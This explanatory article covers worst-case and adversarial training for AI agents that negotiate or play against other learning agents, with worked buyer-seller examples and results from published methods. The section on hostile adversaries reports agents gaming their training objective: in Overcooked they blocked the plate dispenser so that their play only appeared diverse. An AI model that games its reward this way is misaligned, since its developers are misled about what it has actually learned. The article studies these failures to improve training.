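# Training AI agents against worst-case opponents when their counterparts are learning systems

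## What worst-case training is and what it promises

Worst-case training, also called minimax training or adversarial training, has an AI agent practise against an opponent that tries to make the agent's reward as low as possible. The agent learns to get as much reward as it can against that opponent. Developers hope that an agent able to cope with the most damaging opponent will also cope with milder ones. The mathematics behind the method dates from the 1920s. Researchers applied it to learning machines first in small games, then in simulated robots, and later in settings where several agents learn at the same time.

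Software agents now routinely do business with other agents. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes agents that negotiate supplier contracts. In Anthropic's experiment *Project Deal*, agents built on the company's Claude model bought and sold real goods for 69 of its employees, each with a budget of 100 dollars. Researchers also have test markets such as *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an open-source environment where agents transact for consumers and businesses. In all these settings, an agent's earnings depend on other agents that its builder did not design.

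### A buyer, a seller and a guarantee

Suppose a manufacturer uses a buying agent to negotiate the price of a component with a supplier's selling agent. Each unit is worth 100 to the manufacturer and costs the supplier 60 to make. Every month the supplier retrains its selling agent on the previous month's negotiations and deploys the new version.

The buying agent follows a policy, which is a rule that gives its action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each situation. A simple policy might be to open at 65, raise the offer by 5 after each refusal, and walk away at 90. The agent's action space is the set of actions it can take. The selling agent is its counterpart, another agent that it meets in use, which has its own aims and may still be learning.

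If the builder knew the seller's policy, the problem would be easy. Suppose the seller accepts any offer of 65 or more. The buyer's best response, the policy that earns it the most against that seller, is always to offer 65, for a gain of 35 per unit. But if the next monthly update produces a seller that accepts nothing below 80, a buyer that still offers 65 buys nothing. Li, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, describe the same brittleness in agents trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by rewards. Such an agent can settle on a policy that suits only its training partners' current behaviour, and in competitive settings it can do drastically worse once its opponents change theirs.

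Worst-case training removes the guess about the seller. Write π for the agent's policy, σ for the opponent's, and u(π, σ) for the payoff the agent can expect when the two meet. The objective is

$$v = \max_{\pi}\,\min_{\sigma}\; u(\pi,\sigma).$$

In the formula, the inner minimum is a policy's result against the opponent that hurts it most, and the outer maximum selects the policy whose worst result is best. The agent's security value, v, is the most it can guarantee itself whatever the other side does. A policy's exploitability is how far its worst result falls below v, v − min u(π, σ), and is zero for a policy that achieves the guarantee.

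The buying agent's security value is 0. The buyer can avoid a loss by never paying more than 100, but it can't guarantee a gain because the seller can refuse every offer. Any policy that pays at most 100 therefore has an exploitability of zero, even one that never buys anything.

This awkward result arises because trade is a general-sum game, one in which both sides can gain or both can lose. Any price between 60 and 100 leaves both firms better off, and a seller that hurts the buyer by refusing every offer also gives up its own profit. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss, so a purely selfish opponent behaves the same way as a purely hostile one. The worst case is then also the realistic case, and the theory is strongest for these games.

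### Matching pennies

The smallest useful zero-sum game is matching pennies. The agent and its opponent each show one side of a coin at the same time. The agent earns +1 if the sides match and −1 if they differ, and the opponent earns the reverse.

An agent that always shows heads loses every round to an opponent that always shows tails. An opponent can also mismatch any other predictable pattern, such as strict alternation, every time once it has worked the pattern out, so a predictable agent can guarantee itself only −1.

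Now suppose the agent shows heads with probability p. Its expected payoff is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 against heads and 1 − 2p against tails. A hostile opponent picks whichever is lower, which leaves the agent with −|2p − 1|. This worst case is −0.2 at p = 0.6 and reaches its maximum, 0, only at p = 0.5. So the security value is 0, the 60/40 policy has an exploitability of 0.2, and "always heads" has an exploitability of 1. An opponent that knows the 50/50 policy in full gains nothing from it, because it still cannot predict which side the agent will show next.

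A security value is only a guaranteed minimum, and an agent that settles for it gives up what it could gain from a weak opponent's mistakes. The 50/50 policy, for example, earns 0 against every opponent, even one that always shows heads, against which the best response would earn +1 a round.

### The minimax theorem and its conditions

Randomising also removes the advantage of moving second. If the players had to choose fixed sides in turn, whoever chose second would win. If each instead announces a 50/50 mix, the order of the announcements makes no difference. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game works this way. Let A be the table of the agent's payoffs, x the agent's probabilities over its actions, and y the opponent's. Then

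$$\max_{x}\min_{y}\; x^{\top}A\,y \;=\; \min_{y}\max_{x}\; x^{\top}A\,y.$$

The left side is the payoff the agent can guarantee if it commits to its mix first, and the right side is the lowest payoff the opponent can hold the agent to if the opponent commits first. In any game, the left side is at most the right side. Von Neumann's minimax theorem proves that they are equal, and their shared value is the value of the game.

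If training arrives at a pair of policies that are best responses to each other (a Nash equilibrium), the agent's policy in that pair achieves the security value. The theorem guarantees that such a pair exists, but training may not reach it. For example, if two players of matching pennies take turns switching to their best response, they will cycle through the four combinations of heads and tails forever.

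The equality holds when there are two players with exactly opposed payoffs, each has a finite number of actions, and both can randomise. Trading agents violate several of these conditions. When payoffs are not exactly opposed, the agent still has its guaranteed floor, because it can plan as though the other side's payoff were the negative of its own. But there is no longer reason to think a real counterpart would ever push it down to that floor. When the options are infinite, as with a price, the equality still holds if each side's set of options is convex, closed and bounded, and the agent's payoff is continuous, concave in its own choice and convex in the opponent's. Without such conditions, some games have no value.

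Suppose the agent picks a number x between 0 and 1, the opponent picks y in the same range, and the agent earns (x − y)². If the agent commits first to a single number, the opponent copies it and the agent earns 0. If the opponent commits first, its safest number is ½, and the agent earns ¼. These two payoffs differ because the payoff function is not concave in x. Randomising closes the gap here, because an agent that flips a coin between 0 and 1 can expect at least ¼ whatever y is. A policy that outputs one fixed price per situation cannot randomise in this way.

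Neural networks make this even harder because an agent's payoff is almost never concave in the network's weights. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) notes that the minimax solution can be prohibitively hard to find in deep-learning control problems. The theorem's guarantee applies to an exact solution, but a training run reaches an approximate one at best.

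### From grid soccer to walking robots

The idea entered reinforcement learning through games. In 1994 Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, extended it from a single round to play over many steps. In a Markov game the players move through a series of states, and their joint actions determine both the reward and the next state. A standard method for one agent, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of how much action a is worth in state s, and assumes that the agent will take the best action from then on. Littman's version, minimax-Q, keeps an estimate Q(s, a, o) that also depends on the opponent's action o. It then treats each state as a small matrix game with value

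$$V(s) = \max_{\pi}\min_{o}\sum_{a}\pi(a)\,Q(s,a,o),$$

which a linear program can solve. After each step the algorithm moves Q(s, a, o) towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state.

Littman tried this on a two-player soccer game played on a four-by-five grid. As in matching pennies, a clever defender can block any attacker that moves predictably. He trained four policies for a million steps each, then froze them and measured how often each won against a random player, a hand-built player, and a challenger trained to beat it.

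| Policy | Won against random play | Won against hand-built player | Won against its own challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, trained against random play | 99.3% | 48.1% | 35.0% |
| Minimax-Q, trained against minimax-Q | 99.3% | 53.7% | 37.5% |
| Q-learning, trained against random play | 99.4% | 26.1% | 0% |
| Q-learning, trained against Q-learning | 99.5% | 76.3% | 0% |

The Q-learner that had trained against another Q-learner had the best record against both ready-made opponents but won no games against its challenger. Good results against the opponents at hand are therefore weak evidence about the worst case. In a fair game, a policy with zero exploitability should break even with any challenger. The minimax policies fell short of this, which Littman attributed to learning that had not yet converged. *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* reports that minimax-Q was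 later proved to converge. Littman doubted whether the general-sum case has a meaningful solution at all.

A second line of work came from control engineering. Engineers never have a perfect model of the machine they are controlling, so in robust control they treat the model's errors as if an opponent had chosen them. Jun Morimoto and Kenji Doya applied this idea to reinforcement learning in 2005, and Pinto, Davidson and colleagues scaled it up with neural networks in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017). A robot that learns to walk in a simulator often falls over when the friction or its own weight is slightly different. The researchers could not list every possible difference, so they used a second network to stand in for all of them. This adversary pushed on the simulated robot at chosen points, such as the feet of a two-legged walker, and its reward was the negative of the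 robot's. The robot and the adversary took turns learning, each while the other was held fixed.

The results depended heavily on the limit on the adversary's force. At zero force the method is ordinary training, and with too much force the adversary can always stop the robot, which leaves it nothing to learn. Between these extremes, robots trained this way kept their performance better than ordinarily trained ones when Pinto and colleagues changed mass and friction at test time. They also gave up almost no performance in these tasks when there was no disturbance. The best two-legged walker scored 5,854, against 5,418 for ordinary training, and the best one-legged hopper scored 3,590, against 3,614. The balance is delicate, though. According to *Taming the Adversary* (2026), the adversary can learn faster than the agent, which makes the disturbances overly aggressive and training unstable.

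### When the opponent is a learning system

Pinto and colleagues used an adversary to represent physical problems such as slippery floors and misestimated weights. These problems have no aims, so nobody had to ask whether they would choose to behave as the adversary did. The limit on the adversary's force was a judgement about how rough the world might be. A selling agent differs from these physical problems in several ways that matter for training.

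The supplier built its agent to make profitable sales, and most of the policies that would harm the buyer most would also ruin the supplier. A buyer trained only against those policies may be preparing for a seller that no firm would deploy.

The seller also reacts to the buyer, whereas friction stays the same whatever the robot does. The seller's next version learns from negotiations in which the buyer took part, so if the buyer always gives way after the third refusal, a retrained seller will probably refuse three times. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, call systems of interacting agents deeply non-stationary because each agent's behaviour can change the behaviour of the rest. A worst-case policy holds up well against opponents that learn. The 50/50 player of matching pennies still has an expected payoff of 0 a round against an opponent that has studied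 ten thousand of its earlier rounds. An agent that keeps adapting has no such protection by default because, as Littman pointed out in 1994, an opponent could lead it to learn a poor policy and then exploit that policy.

Finally, a supplier that replaces the model underneath its selling agent may well give the buyer a very different counterpart overnight. Tomašev and colleagues expect newly released systems to keep bringing new adaptive behaviours, and they cite early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), Claude agents haggled over books on behalf of employees, and the researchers re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did.

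In principle, a worst-case policy needs no revision when a new version of the seller appears, because the minimum in its objective already covers every policy the new version could follow. This is the method's main attraction, and it depends on two assumptions. The first is that the new seller is playing the same game. If it offers rebates or two-year contracts that the training never included, the guarantee does not cover them. The second is that the training found the minimum, which can fail to happen even in Go, a game that meets every condition of von Neumann's theorem. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, put a superhuman Go program through nine rounds of adversarial training, then beat it in 81% of games with a new adversary trained on less than 5% of the compute used to train the program.

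A builder who wants a floor that holds for the buying agent has the following work to do, roughly in this order:

1. Decide what to assume about the opponent's aims: pure damage to the buyer, its own profit, or something in between.
2. Build an opponent that can find damaging moves. The technique depends on the action space. With a price, training can follow the slope of the payoff towards worse outcomes. Separate moves or words offer no slope to follow, and options without an upper limit may leave no worst case to find.
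3. Freeze the finished agent and train new opponents against it, since its record against the old ones proves little.
4. Plan for counterparts that go on learning after deployment, where the builder also has to watch regret, the gap between what the agent earned and what it could have earned.

These problems involve numbers in market making and pricing, but sentences in negotiation between language models, where no one can even list the opponent's possible moves.

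## Deciding what the opponent is assumed to want

A trained adversary is an opponent built to expose an agent's weaknesses. Like the agent, it learns from a reward, and whoever sets that reward assumes something about what real counterparts want. Selfish and hostile opponents behave alike in zero-sum games, but in trade, a buying agent will learn different habits from a seller rewarded for making money than from one rewarded for hurting the buyer.

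Builders have four main options. The adversary can minimise the agent's payoff, however much this lowers its own. It can look for situations where the agent earns much less than it could have. It can harm the agent only in ways that would make sense for a self-interested player. Or the builder can combine a hostile opponent with a forecast of the likely opponent.

### A single offer to an unknown seller

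Suppose the buyer values an item at 100 and makes one offer, which the seller accepts or refuses. The builder considers four possible sellers. The lowest prices that three of them will accept are 61, 80 and 99, and the fourth refuses every offer. Only offers of 61, 80 and 99 are worth considering. An offer of 70, for example, would be accepted by the same seller as 61 but cost the buyer more.

| Offer | Gain if seller accepts 61 | Gain if seller wants 80 | Gain if seller wants 99 | Gain if seller refuses everything | Largest regret |
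|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | 39 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 80 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| 99 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 38 |

When the set of opponents includes the refusing seller, every offer has a guaranteed payoff of 0. A payoff-minimising adversary soon learns to refuse, and the buyer then earns 0 whatever it does. Reinforcement learning makes an action more likely when it has earned more than the alternatives, so a buyer whose offers all earn the same has nothing to learn from. Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, had the same problem when training language models. Their algorithm compares each attempt with the average of its group, so a penalty that is identical for every attempt cancels out and has no effect on training.

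If the builder removes the seller that refuses every offer, the training signal returns, but the buyer learns to offer 99. The most demanding seller accepts nothing else, so only that offer guarantees the buyer a positive payoff, which is 1. The buyer also pays 99 to a seller that would have accepted 61.

A buyer that minimizes its largest regret chooses differently and offers 80. An offer's regret against a given seller is the best gain available from that seller minus the gain the offer brings. For an offer of 80, this is 39 − 20 = 19 against the cheapest seller, 0 against the middle one, and 1 against the most demanding one. Its largest regret is therefore 19, compared with 20 for an offer of 61 and 38 for an offer of 99. The refusing seller doesn't affect the choice, because no buyer can gain anything from it and every offer therefore has zero regret against it.

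These figures are for single offers. A buyer that offers 61 with probability 19/39 and 80 otherwise lowers its largest expected regret to about 9.7. Randomising doesn't help the worst-case buyer, which can guarantee itself 1 only by always offering 99.

### An adversary that only does damage

The payoff-minimising adversary solves

$$\min_{\sigma} u(\pi,\sigma),$$

with π for the agent's policy and σ for the adversary's, as before. This asks little of the builder, who doesn't need to estimate the supplier's costs or guess its strategy. Whatever guarantee comes out of training also covers counterparts that are malicious, broken or badly trained.

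Outside zero-sum games, though, an adversary trained to minimise the agent's payoff can engage in self-sabotage, hurting the agent by acting against its own interest in the underlying game. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a small game in which both players receive the same payoff. The agent chooses A or B and its partner chooses C, D or E. E gives both players -1 whatever the agent does, so a partner with a hostile reward always plays E. A and B then score the same, and the agent learns nothing about playing with partners that choose C or D.

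The same thing happened in Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and serve meals together. Lauffer and colleagues tested two earlier methods that reward agents for scoring badly with partners outside their own pair, to encourage each pair to develop a distinct style of play. Instead, the agents learned an easier strategy, which was to block the plate dispenser so that nobody could serve anything. Scores with outside partners fell to 2 or below, compared with 220 to 240 within a pair, so the pairs appeared to have developed a wide variety of styles.

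Physical adversaries also have a version of this problem. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, trained a simulated one-legged robot against an adversary that twisted its joints. Over 300 rounds of training, they raised the adversary's strength from a tenth of the robot's to equal to it. At full strength, the adversary drove the robot's reward to zero and kept it there. Pinto and colleagues had avoided this by limiting the adversary's force. A bargaining adversary can't be limited in a comparable way, because a refusal is the same action whether it is shrewd or ruinous, and a builder can't ban refusals when real sellers have to turn down some offers.

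### Minimising regret

Minimax regret replaces the agent's payoff with its shortfall:

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\sigma}\Big[\max_{\pi'}u(\pi',\sigma)-u(\pi,\sigma)\Big].$$

The inner maximum over π′ is the most that any policy could have earned against opponent σ. Dennis and colleagues trace minimax regret to the decision theorist Leonard Savage, who proposed it as a rule for choosing when probabilities are unknown. Abraham Wald had proposed the worst-case rule for the same situation.

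Nobody knows the best attainable payoff in a complicated environment, so PAIRED, a method from Dennis and colleagues, estimates it with a second learning agent, the antagonist. An adversary designs an environment, such as a maze, and both the agent in training and the antagonist try to solve it. The adversary and the antagonist each receive a reward equal to the antagonist's score minus the agent's, and the agent receives the negative of that difference. Both agents score the same on an unsolvable maze, so the adversary gets no reward for designing one. It does best with mazes that the antagonist can solve and the agent can't yet. When faster solutions score higher, the adversary also gains by choosing the easiest of these mazes, so the mazes tend to get harder as the agent improves.

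Dennis and colleagues proved that if training reaches an equilibrium, with the adversary and antagonist jointly best-responding to the agent, the agent's policy minimises its largest regret. They did not prove that training reaches one. Agents trained this way solved 40% of attempts at a hand-built labyrinth they had never seen and 18% at a harder maze. Agents trained against a payoff-minimising adversary solved 10% and 0%, and agents trained on random layouts solved neither.

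A second theorem gives conditions under which minimising regret is clearly sensible. If every outcome is a success or a failure, the gap between the two classes is larger than the spread within either, and some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, then minimax regret will choose such a policy. Mazes roughly meet these conditions, but the buyer's problem does not. A deal is worth anything from 1 to 39 and failing to make one is worth 0, so the spread among successes (38) far exceeds the gap between the worst success and failure (1). An offer of 99 would secure a deal with every seller willing to trade, yet minimax regret selects an offer of 80, which the most demanding of them rejects.

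The choice also depends on which sellers the builder includes. Without the seller that wants 80, an offer of 61 has a largest regret of only 1 and becomes the best choice. The worst-case buyer would still offer 99. Minimising regret therefore means the builder does not have to rule out hopeless sellers, but it makes getting the rest of the list right more important.

PAIRED has a further problem when the adversary is another player. A maze is the same for everyone who walks through it, but a seller can respond to how each buyer behaves. It could trade generously with any buyer that opens the way the antagonist does and refuse the rest. The agent would then show a large regret only because it could not have known the signal. Lauffer and colleagues found that PAIRED did fail through self-sabotage in this setting.

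### Requiring the adversary to be rational

Lauffer and colleagues keep the hostile objective but restrict the policies that the adversary may use. They call this rationality-preserving policy optimisation. Applied to a payoff-minimising adversary, it becomes

$$\min_{\sigma} u(\pi,\sigma)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sigma\in \mathrm{BR}(\pi')\ \text{for some } \pi',$$

where BR(π′) is the set of policies that earn the opponent the most against π′. The policy π′ can be any policy the agent might have played, and need not be the one it is playing now. So the adversary may do harm, but only by behaving in a way that would be ideal against somebody. In a zero-sum game the constraint changes nothing, because the most damaging policy is already a best response to the agent.

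In the three-column game, E is never a best response, so the adversary can no longer play it. If the agent plays A, the adversary now plays D, which would be a good response if the agent played B. The agent can correct for this, and it ends up playing A and B equally often, which earns it at least 0.5 on average against any rational partner.

The seller's production cost is 60, so as long as the buyer's offers are 61, 80 and 99, accepting any of them brings a profit and refusing everything is never a best response. Holding out for 99 passes the test because it is a best response to a buyer that gives in and pays 99. It can be the only sensible policy when there are several rounds of haggling and the buyer raises its offer after every refusal until it reaches 99. Requiring rationality therefore restores the training signal but doesn't remove hard bargaining, and a buyer trained for the worst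 case will still offer 99.

Lauffer and colleagues saw the same pattern in chicken, a game where each player can yield or press ahead. If only one presses, it gains 1 and the other loses 1, but if both press, each loses 10. Pressing is the best response to a player that yields, so the constraint permits it. With or without the constraint, the adversary always pressed and the agent learned to yield.

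The definition also has a loophole. If the buyer could offer 50, the seller that refuses everything would return to the set. A seller with costs of 60 is right to refuse a buyer that always offers 50, and the definition doesn't restrict how the seller would answer an offer of 80, which this buyer never makes. A builder could close the loophole by requiring a best response to a buyer that makes every possible offer at least occasionally. In the single-offer game, though, this stricter rule would also exclude the seller that holds out for 99, since turning down 80 forgoes a profit of 20. Holding out makes strict economic sense only when refusing now can bring a better offer later.

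### How rational policy gradient works

The constraint is hard to impose directly, because checking it would mean searching through every policy the agent might have played. Rational policy gradient, the algorithm of Lauffer and colleagues, avoids this search by splitting the adversary's job between two networks. In the buyer's case, one network is the selling adversary, which trains in a separate copy of the game and is rewarded there only for its own profit. The other, the manipulator, plays the buyer in that copy and adjusts its play so that the seller learns to play in a way that harms the real buyer.

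One round of training goes as follows:

1. Make a temporary copy of the seller.
2. Let the copy play against the manipulator and take one or more learning steps towards higher profit.
3. Let the updated copy play against the real buyer, and record the buyer's payoff.
4. Adjust the manipulator in the direction that would have made this payoff lower.
5. Discard the copy, and let the actual seller take an ordinary learning step towards higher profit against the manipulator.
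6. Let the buyer take an ordinary learning step towards a higher payoff against the seller.

Step 4 is the unusual one. Let θ stand for the seller's parameters, φ for the manipulator's, and u_S for the seller's profit. With a single lookahead step, the two updates are

$$\theta'=\theta+\alpha\nabla_{\theta}\,u_S(\phi,\theta),\qquad \phi\leftarrow\phi-\beta\nabla_{\phi}\,u\big(\pi,\theta'(\phi)\big),$$

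where α and β are step sizes. The manipulator never meets the real buyer. It affects the buyer's payoff only through what the seller learns, so the algorithm has to differentiate through the seller's own learning step. This is a use of opponent shaping, a family of techniques for influencing how other learners develop.

For example, a manipulator that gives in at 99 trains a seller to hold out for 99. A manipulator that makes profitable offers can't train a seller to reject them all, because the seller earns nothing by refusing.

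A seller that has only played the manipulator might also do badly against the real buyer just because the buyer is unfamiliar. The researchers therefore mixed in a small share of practice with the real partner, weighted at 0.1 to 0.15 in the larger games. Too much would leave the manipulator with no influence. They discarded the manipulator when training ended.

Most of the head-to-head results come from a grid game in which two players collect red and green coins. When the players meet, the game draws one coin from each player's collection, and both earn 1 if the colours match. In the version used here, neither player can see where the other is. The table below gives the agent's reward at the end of training, followed by its reward against two new adversaries. Both adversaries had to be rational, but one was trained to minimise the agent's reward and the other to maximise the agent's regret.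 In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself.

| Training method | End of training | Reward-minimising attack | Regret-maximising attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Adversarial training | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training, corrected | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| PAIRED | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| PAIRED, corrected | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Plain adversarial training ended at a reward of 0 because the adversary collected no coins. The corrected version ended at 0.65 and held up against both attacks. Corrected PAIRED did even better in training and against the regret-maximising attack. That attack cut the self-play agent's reward from 0.98 to 0.16. The reward-minimising attack missed this weakness almost entirely, and Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge that this attack finds flaws inconsistently.

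In Overcooked, a self-play agent that scored 240 with a copy of itself scored 4.6 with a rational adversary. The agent had come to rely on both cooks moving clockwise around the small kitchen, and the adversary moved the other way. Two cooks who both moved anticlockwise would also do well, so an ordinary partner could choose that direction and expose the flaw by accident.

In the experiments on diverse play, adding manipulators made training about three times slower. Differentiating through another agent's learning also gives noisy estimates, so the algorithm needs large batches of games. Lauffer and colleagues have no proof that their adversaries converge to rational policies. A further concern for a trading agent is that both players shared a single reward in all of the larger test games, so the evidence on players with conflicting interests comes from small payoff tables like the one for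 chicken.

### Combining a forecast with the worst case

A firm that has bought from the same supplier for a year knows a good deal about its selling agent, and none of the objectives so far use that knowledge. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, considered a similar case in poker, where a player has a model of an earlier version of an opposing program and expects the new version to be mostly the same. Their restricted Nash response assumes that the opponent follows the model, σ_fix, with probability p and is otherwise free to play as it likes. In a zero-sum game the agent solves

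$$\max_{\pi}\Big[p\,u(\pi,\sigma_{\text{fix}})+(1-p)\min_{\sigma}u(\pi,\sigma)\Big].$$

At p = 0 this is ordinary worst-case play, and at p = 1 it is a best response to the model. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes the same problem as a game that opens with a coin flip, seen only by the opponent, that decides whether the opponent must follow the model. Standard equilibrium solvers can therefore handle it. Johanson and colleagues also proved that no other policy with the same or lower exploitability earns more against the model than the policy this produces.

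They tested the method in two-player limit Texas hold'em, measuring winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand. A player that always folds loses 750. Their best response to a weak program named A60 won 2,170 from it but lost an average of 142 across eight opponents, including A60. A restricted Nash response with an exploitability of about 100 won 582 from A60 and averaged a gain of 78 across the same eight. A near-equilibrium program, which used no model, won 93 from A60 and averaged a gain of 56. Three of the seven restricted responses they built averaged slightly less than the near-equilibrium program.

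The amount of safety a player gives up to exploit an opponent depends on the game. Li, Handina and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs*, worked out the exact trade-off for matching pennies. Suppose a player follows its forecast with probability λ and plays 50/50 otherwise. It falls short of the best possible payoff by up to 1 − λ if the forecast is right and by up to 1 + λ if it is wrong. No other policy can reduce one of these maximum shortfalls without increasing the other. The trade-off is better in poker, presumably because the game has many separate decisions and some of them can exploit an opponent's habits at little risk. Against one opponent in a miniature poker game, Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, found that setting p to 0.5 captured 46% of the gain from a full best response, with only 6% of its exploitability.

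A stricter standard is safe opponent exploitation, defined in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) as exploiting an opponent's mistakes while still expecting at least the value of the game. Such methods have worked in small games where the equilibrium is known, but they don't scale to games like no-limit Texas hold'em, where even strong programs simplify the game to compute an equilibrium.

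Li and Huang relax the standard by allowing a fixed amount of exploitability. Their agent starts at the equilibrium and counts how often the opponent takes each kind of action. It treats a habit as real only once a confidence interval separates it from equilibrium play. It then computes restricted responses for a range of values of p. Before using one, it calculates exactly how much a perfect opponent could win against it, and rejects the response if that amount exceeds the limit. A bad forecast can therefore reduce the agent's gains, but its expected loss stays within the limit.

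With a budget of 0.15 chips a hand, the agent earned 0.209 chips a hand more than equilibrium play, averaged over 24 opponents. A simpler agent flipped a coin between equilibrium play and a full best response to the same forecast. It earned about as much, 0.227, but a perfect opponent could have won up to 2.04 chips a hand from it. Li and Huang also tried an opponent that showed an obvious weakness and then switched to punishing whoever exploited it. Their agent lost 0.009 chips a hand to this trick, while the same system without a budget lost 1.25.

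This caution slows learning. The agent was tested against twelve opponents whose errors were small and spread over many decisions, and it had found something to exploit in only one of them after 800 hands and in seven after 5,000. The exact safety check also works only in games small enough to search completely.

### Why the combination is harder in trade

All of these guarantees assume a zero-sum game. Damer and Gini (2017), in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, explain that in other games a limit on worst-case losses can fail to constrain the agent. If the opponent has a punishing move that leaves the agent equally badly off whatever the agent does, every policy has the same worst case. The limit then excludes no policy, and the agent plays a best response to its forecast, as it would without a safety rule.

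The seller that refuses everything has such a move. Suppose the buyer forecasts that the seller wants 80. With the refusing seller in the set, the worst-case term is 0 for every offer, so the buyer offers 80 however little it trusts the forecast. Without the refusing seller, an offer of 80 is worth 20p and an offer of 99 is worth 1, so the buyer offers 80 whenever p is above 5%. In poker, p controlled risk gradually, but it doesn't in either of these cases. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) proposes a way to extend restricted Nash responses to games with several players or partly shared interests, but the builder still has to decide what the unpredictable part of the opponent is trying to do.

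Damer and Gini assume that the opponent is trying to earn money. In their method, the opponent follows the forecast with probability w, and otherwise sees the agent's policy and best-responds to it. A separate rule limits how far the agent's worst result may fall below its security value. With the forecast of 80, and that limit loose enough not to bind, an offer of 80 earns the buyer 20 whether the seller follows the forecast or best-responds. An offer of 61 earns 39 if the seller best-responds, because a seller with costs of 60 would accept it, and nothing if the seller follows the forecast. The buyer should therefore offer 61 when w is below about 0.49 and 80 when it is above. The method excludes any seller that holds out today to get a better offer next month.

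The agent estimates w from the opponent's past moves by comparing how likely those moves were under the forecast with how likely a best-responder was to make them. In Damer and Gini's tests, it recognised a best-responding opponent within 10 to 20 rounds. It had more difficulty with an opponent that changed its behaviour after 50 rounds, because by then it had built up such high confidence in its forecast, and such a large allowance for risk, that it didn't adapt until the forecast reflected the change. A supplier that retrains its selling agent every month could unintentionally cause the same problem.

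The exact calculations are infeasible for language models, so Arumugam and colleagues use a rougher mixture. They reward a model for its average payoff against cooperative opponents and subtract a weighted penalty for the average advantage that a pool of hostile opponents gains over it. Further penalties discourage collusion and harm to third parties. In three-card Kuhn poker, both models they trained reached a point where the hostile pool had no advantage over them. They note that this result estimates performance against the pool, not the true worst case, so an opponent outside the pool could still beat the trained model.

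## Building the opponent when actions are continuous

Whatever goal the builder gives the adversary, an algorithm has to find actions that further it. When actions are continuous, like forces or the prices that market-making agents quote, the algorithm can use the gradient of the agent's payoff to find actions that lower it. This is impossible when actions are discrete, like game moves or words.

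Most of the methods below use two networks, an actor and a critic. The actor carries out the policy, and the critic estimates Q, the total future reward an action will lead to. Training adjusts the actor towards actions with higher estimated Q. An adversary can be trained the same way, but towards actions that lower the agent's Q.

### Taking turns

The plainest way to train an agent and an adversary together is to alternate between them, as Pinto and colleagues did with their walking robots. In round k, the adversary σ learns against a fixed agent π, and the agent then learns against the fixed adversary:

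$$\sigma_{k+1}\approx\arg\min_{\sigma}u(\pi_k,\sigma),\qquad \pi_{k+1}\approx\arg\max_{\pi}u(\pi,\sigma_{k+1}).$$

While one side trains, the other's policy is fixed, so each turn is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem that any standard algorithm can handle. The builder has to train a second learner and choose how long each turn lasts. Short turns produce a weak adversary, while long turns let the agent specialise against the latest adversary and lose its defences against earlier ones.

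*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) applies this scheme to simulated cars. Its adversary, part of a system called ADV-0, generates paths for nearby traffic and is trained to favor those that lower the car's estimated reward, while a penalty keeps the traffic close to ordinary driving. Averaged over six learning algorithms and five test environments, cars trained this way crashed in 24.0% of scenarios, compared with 25.8% when the adversary could only choose among paths from a fixed generator and 32.0% for cars trained on replayed traffic.

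An adversary that always chose the most damaging path produced worse drivers than one that chose among harmful paths with some randomness, probably because the first adversary overwhelmed the car early in training. The paper also proves that the process converges, but only for an idealised version in which each turn finds an exact solution.

### M3DDPG: a worst case inside the critic

Li and colleagues designed M3DDPG (minimax multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient) to prepare agents for opponents whose policies change after training. It was an early neural-network approach to this problem, and it needs no separate adversary.

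Their starting point was MADDPG, a method for training several agents at once. In MADDPG, each agent's critic sees every agent's action during training, although the actor sees only its own observations. The critic can therefore estimate what the agent would earn if the others acted differently. M3DDPG uses this to train the critic towards the target

$$y=r_i+\gamma\min_{a'_{-i}}Q_i(x',a'_i,a'_{-i}).$$

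Here r is agent i's reward, γ is the discount factor, x′ is the next state, a′ᵢ is the agent's own next action and a′₋ᵢ is the other agents' next actions. MADDPG's target is the same without the minimum. With the minimum, Q estimates the discounted reward the agent will receive if the others choose the actions that are worst for it from the next step onwards, much as in Littman's minimax-Q. The actor then learns to choose actions that do well against these worst-case opponents.

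Finding the minimum exactly is intractable, because Q is a neural network with many hills and valleys, and even a long downhill search would be too slow to repeat at every update. M3DDPG takes a single step from each opponent's current action instead:

$$\hat a_j=a_j-\alpha\,\nabla_{a_j}Q_i(x,a_1,\dots,a_N).$$

This requires only one additional gradient computation. For example, if a seller currently asks 80, the step might raise the price to 82, and the buyer would practise against that higher price.

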